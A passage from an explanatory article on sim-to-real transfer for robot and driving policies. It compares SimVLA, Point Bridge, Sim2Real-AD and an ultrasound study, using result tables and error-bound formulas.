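The table compares it with π0.5, a general robot model that Baik and Lee fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task, all from the mock kitchen. Task progress is the share of a task's steps that the robot completed.

| Place | SimVLA, progress | SimVLA, full successes | Fine-tuned π0.5, progress | Fine-tuned π0.5, full successes |
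|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 54.4% | 38 of 100 | 67.8% | 58 of 100 |
| Pantry | 57% | 26 of 60 | 21% | 3 of 60 |
| Real home | 58.5% | 9 of 20 | 29% | 0 of 20 |

Real demonstrations worked better than simulated variety in the room where people had recorded them, but worse everywhere else. The robot still failed in more than half of its attempts.

SimVLA used no real data to train the policy, but needed the real robot to calibrate the simulator. Baik and Lee replayed real arm movements in simulation and adjusted the simulated physics, which cut the average difference between real and simulated hand positions from 83.4 to 13.3 mm. An image translator could not have corrected that error. The reported training runs took about 1,272 GPU-hours.

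### Reducing both domains to points

*POINT BRIDGE* (Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy on 3D points from the relevant objects, which both a simulator and a real camera can supply. The policy receives no colour, texture or background. On the robot, one ready-made model identifies the objects the instruction involves, others locate and outline them, and a stereo network estimates their depth. The program then samples 128 points on each object and places them in 3D relative to the robot's base. In simulation, it takes the points from the 3D object models, keeps only those on surfaces the real camera would see, and adds random noise of about 1 cm.

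Haldar and colleagues tested three tasks with bowls, plates and mugs, with 30 attempts at each. These are the results for policies trained on one task at a time:

| Policy input | Training data | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Real demonstrations | 30 of 90 |
| Images | Real and simulated | 33 of 90 |
| Points | Simulated only | 68 of 90 |
| Points | Real demonstrations | 74 of 90 |
| Points | Real and simulated | 88 of 90 |

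Image policies trained only in simulation failed completely. But using points as input also raised successes from 30 to 74 when all the training data was real. Much of the advantage therefore comes from points being easier to learn from, and only part of it from closing the visual gap.

Point Bridge still has to convert every camera image into points at deployment, which limited the policy to 5 commands a second, compared with 15 for the image policies. The real and simulated points also have to match closely. Successes fell from 68 to 40 when an ordinary depth camera replaced the stereo network, and to 25 when the simulated points covered all sides of an object rather than only the visible ones. The method is close to real-to-sim translation, except that the engineers pick the target format before they train the policy. Haldar and colleagues warn that discarding the background can hurt performance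 in cluttered scenes.

Yao and colleagues compared ways of randomising, Baik and Lee compared simulated with real training data, and Haldar and colleagues compared points with images. None of the three studies tested a deployment translator. Their success rates cannot be compared with those of RCAN or the depth models, because the tasks have almost nothing in common.

### Retraining on the converter's mistakes

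Engineers can combine translation with changes to the training by converting the real images and retraining the policy on the converter's imperfect output. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for a full-size electric van.

The original policy learned in CARLA from a perfect bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings with a separate layer for each kind of object. A real van has no such map, so a converter makes one from its front camera. A ready-made network labels each pixel with a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, and a geometric formula projects the labels onto the ground. The formula needs no training, but it assumes a flat road and requires the camera's height and angle.

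The converted maps are poor. On 200 simulated frames, the converter marked 51% of the map as road, when the true share was 31%. The overlap between converted and true road (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either) was 0.35. For lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians, the overlap was below 0.01, partly because the converter puts objects only roughly in the right place. The errors are at least steady, since the road areas in successive frames of real footage overlapped by 0.94 on average.

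Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy for about a million steps with perfect maps, then for another 500,000 with maps that the converter had made from simulated camera images. They also changed its output from pedal and steering commands to a desired speed and a path curvature κ. Simple formulas convert these into commands for each vehicle. The steering angle, for example, is arctan(Lκ), where L is the distance between the axles. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes.

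In simulation, the changes lost more routes than they recovered. The original policy completed 57% of routes with perfect maps. With the new outputs it completed 37%, and after retraining on converted maps, 27%. The original policy, placed unchanged behind the converter, completed 20%. The retrained policy thus completed about two more routes in 30, but the two policies also had different outputs, so retraining may not explain the whole difference.

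On the road, the van succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at following a car, 16 of 20 at passing a parked vehicle, and 15 of 20 at a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby. These tasks were much easier than the simulated routes. A safety layer limited the van to 15 km/h and could apply the brakes, and all the tests took place on one day. A second policy, trained with a simpler reward, had never learned when to stop, and it succeeded only 14, 5 and 2 times on the same tasks even with the same converter. The team did not try a policy without the retraining on the van, so the road tests do not show how much the retraining helped.

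The paper also gives a lower limit on the total reward the policy earns on the real vehicle:

real reward ≥ simulated reward − C₁ε₁ − C₂ε₂ − 2Rδ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε₁ is the average error in the converted map, and ε₂ is the error in following the commanded curve. C₁ grows with the policy's sensitivity to its input, and C₂ with the square of the speed. R is the largest possible reward per step, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. δ measures how much the converted maps on the road, as a collection, differ from those in the second stage of training. It is 0 if the two collections are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

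Huang and colleagues do not calculate this limit, but with their γ of 0.98, its last term becomes 5,000Rδ. The total reward can only lie between −50R and 50R, so the formula guarantees nothing unless δ is below 100/5,000, or 0.02. At that value, even the best possible classifier could tell a converted road image from a converted simulator image only 51% of the time. Real and simulated streets are very likely easier to tell apart than that. The formula is useful as a list of errors to reduce, but it does not explain why the van succeeded.

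### Image scores and policy success

Image-quality scores can be a poor guide to whether a policy will work, as the results of BDA and the camera depth models showed. The ultrasound study *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity* offers an explanation. A robot arm moves an ultrasound probe over a phantom, an artificial stand-in for a patient, until the image shows a chosen cross-section. During training, a generator turns the simulated anatomy into realistic ultrasound images. The finished policy receives real images directly, and it succeeded in 390 of 400 attempts.

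The researchers looked at how important features, such as the outline of a blood vessel, change when the probe makes the same small movement in simulation and in reality. They assume that near the target, the mismatch between these changes is at most d + mΔ, where Δ is the size of the movement. The constant d covers differences that exist even when the probe is still, and m describes how fast the mismatch grows with movement. If each step in simulation shrinks the typical error by a factor ρ, then on the real robot

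next error ≤ (ρ + CKm) × current error + (Cd + B)

C is how much a mismatch affects the next error, K limits how far the probe moves for a given error, and B covers other constant errors, such as a fixed offset in the image.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the constant part, Cd + B, is 0.1 mm. If m is zero, the error settles at no more than 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 1 mm. Doubling the constant part only doubles this limit. But if CKm is 0.08, the limit rises to 5 mm, and if CKm reaches 0.1, the formula no longer guarantees that the error settles at all. A score for single images cannot separate harmless mismatch from dangerous mismatch, because it does not measure how the images change as the robot moves.

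Success in the simulator can be misleading in the same way. When the ultrasound team deliberately increased the mismatch that grows with movement, success in simulation and success on the real robot diverged. The Duckietown results show a similar divergence. On the simulated counterpart of the first real track, the unrandomised policy, the teacher and the student drove almost equal distances (10.95, 10.54 and 11.39).

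The ultrasound generator works during training, so its 390 successes are not evidence for translating at deployment. The error analysis applies in both settings, because it concerns only how the policy's input responds to the robot's movement. A translator that always draws a doorway 5 cm too far left adds a constant error, but one that shifts the doorway as the robot approaches can stop the robot from correcting its course.

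### When each route is cheaper

A translator takes more work for each new place or sensor, while changing the training takes work only once. Translation is therefore less work when a good policy already exists, retraining it would be slow or impossible, and the robot works in a few known places. A depth translator saves even more work because it can serve many places and policies. The task must also leave enough time to process each frame.

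Changing the training takes less work when a robot will enter many places nobody has photographed. SimVLA needed no new data for the pantry or the home. Not all of its 1,272 GPU-hours went to visual robustness, since the same training also taught the robot its tasks. Training changes also suit fast control and small onboard computers, because they usually add no computation at deployment. They are least attractive when the policy learns from a rare reward, as in Zhang's search for a chair.

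A shared format such as points makes most sense before anyone has trained a policy, and for tasks with a few objects that a ready-made model can recognise. Retraining on converted images is worth the extra work if the converter makes consistent mistakes that the simulator can reproduce. For the van, it added 50% to the number of training steps.

The grasping experiments suggest that real-world practice may take less effort than any of these methods if the robot can practise safely and check its own success.
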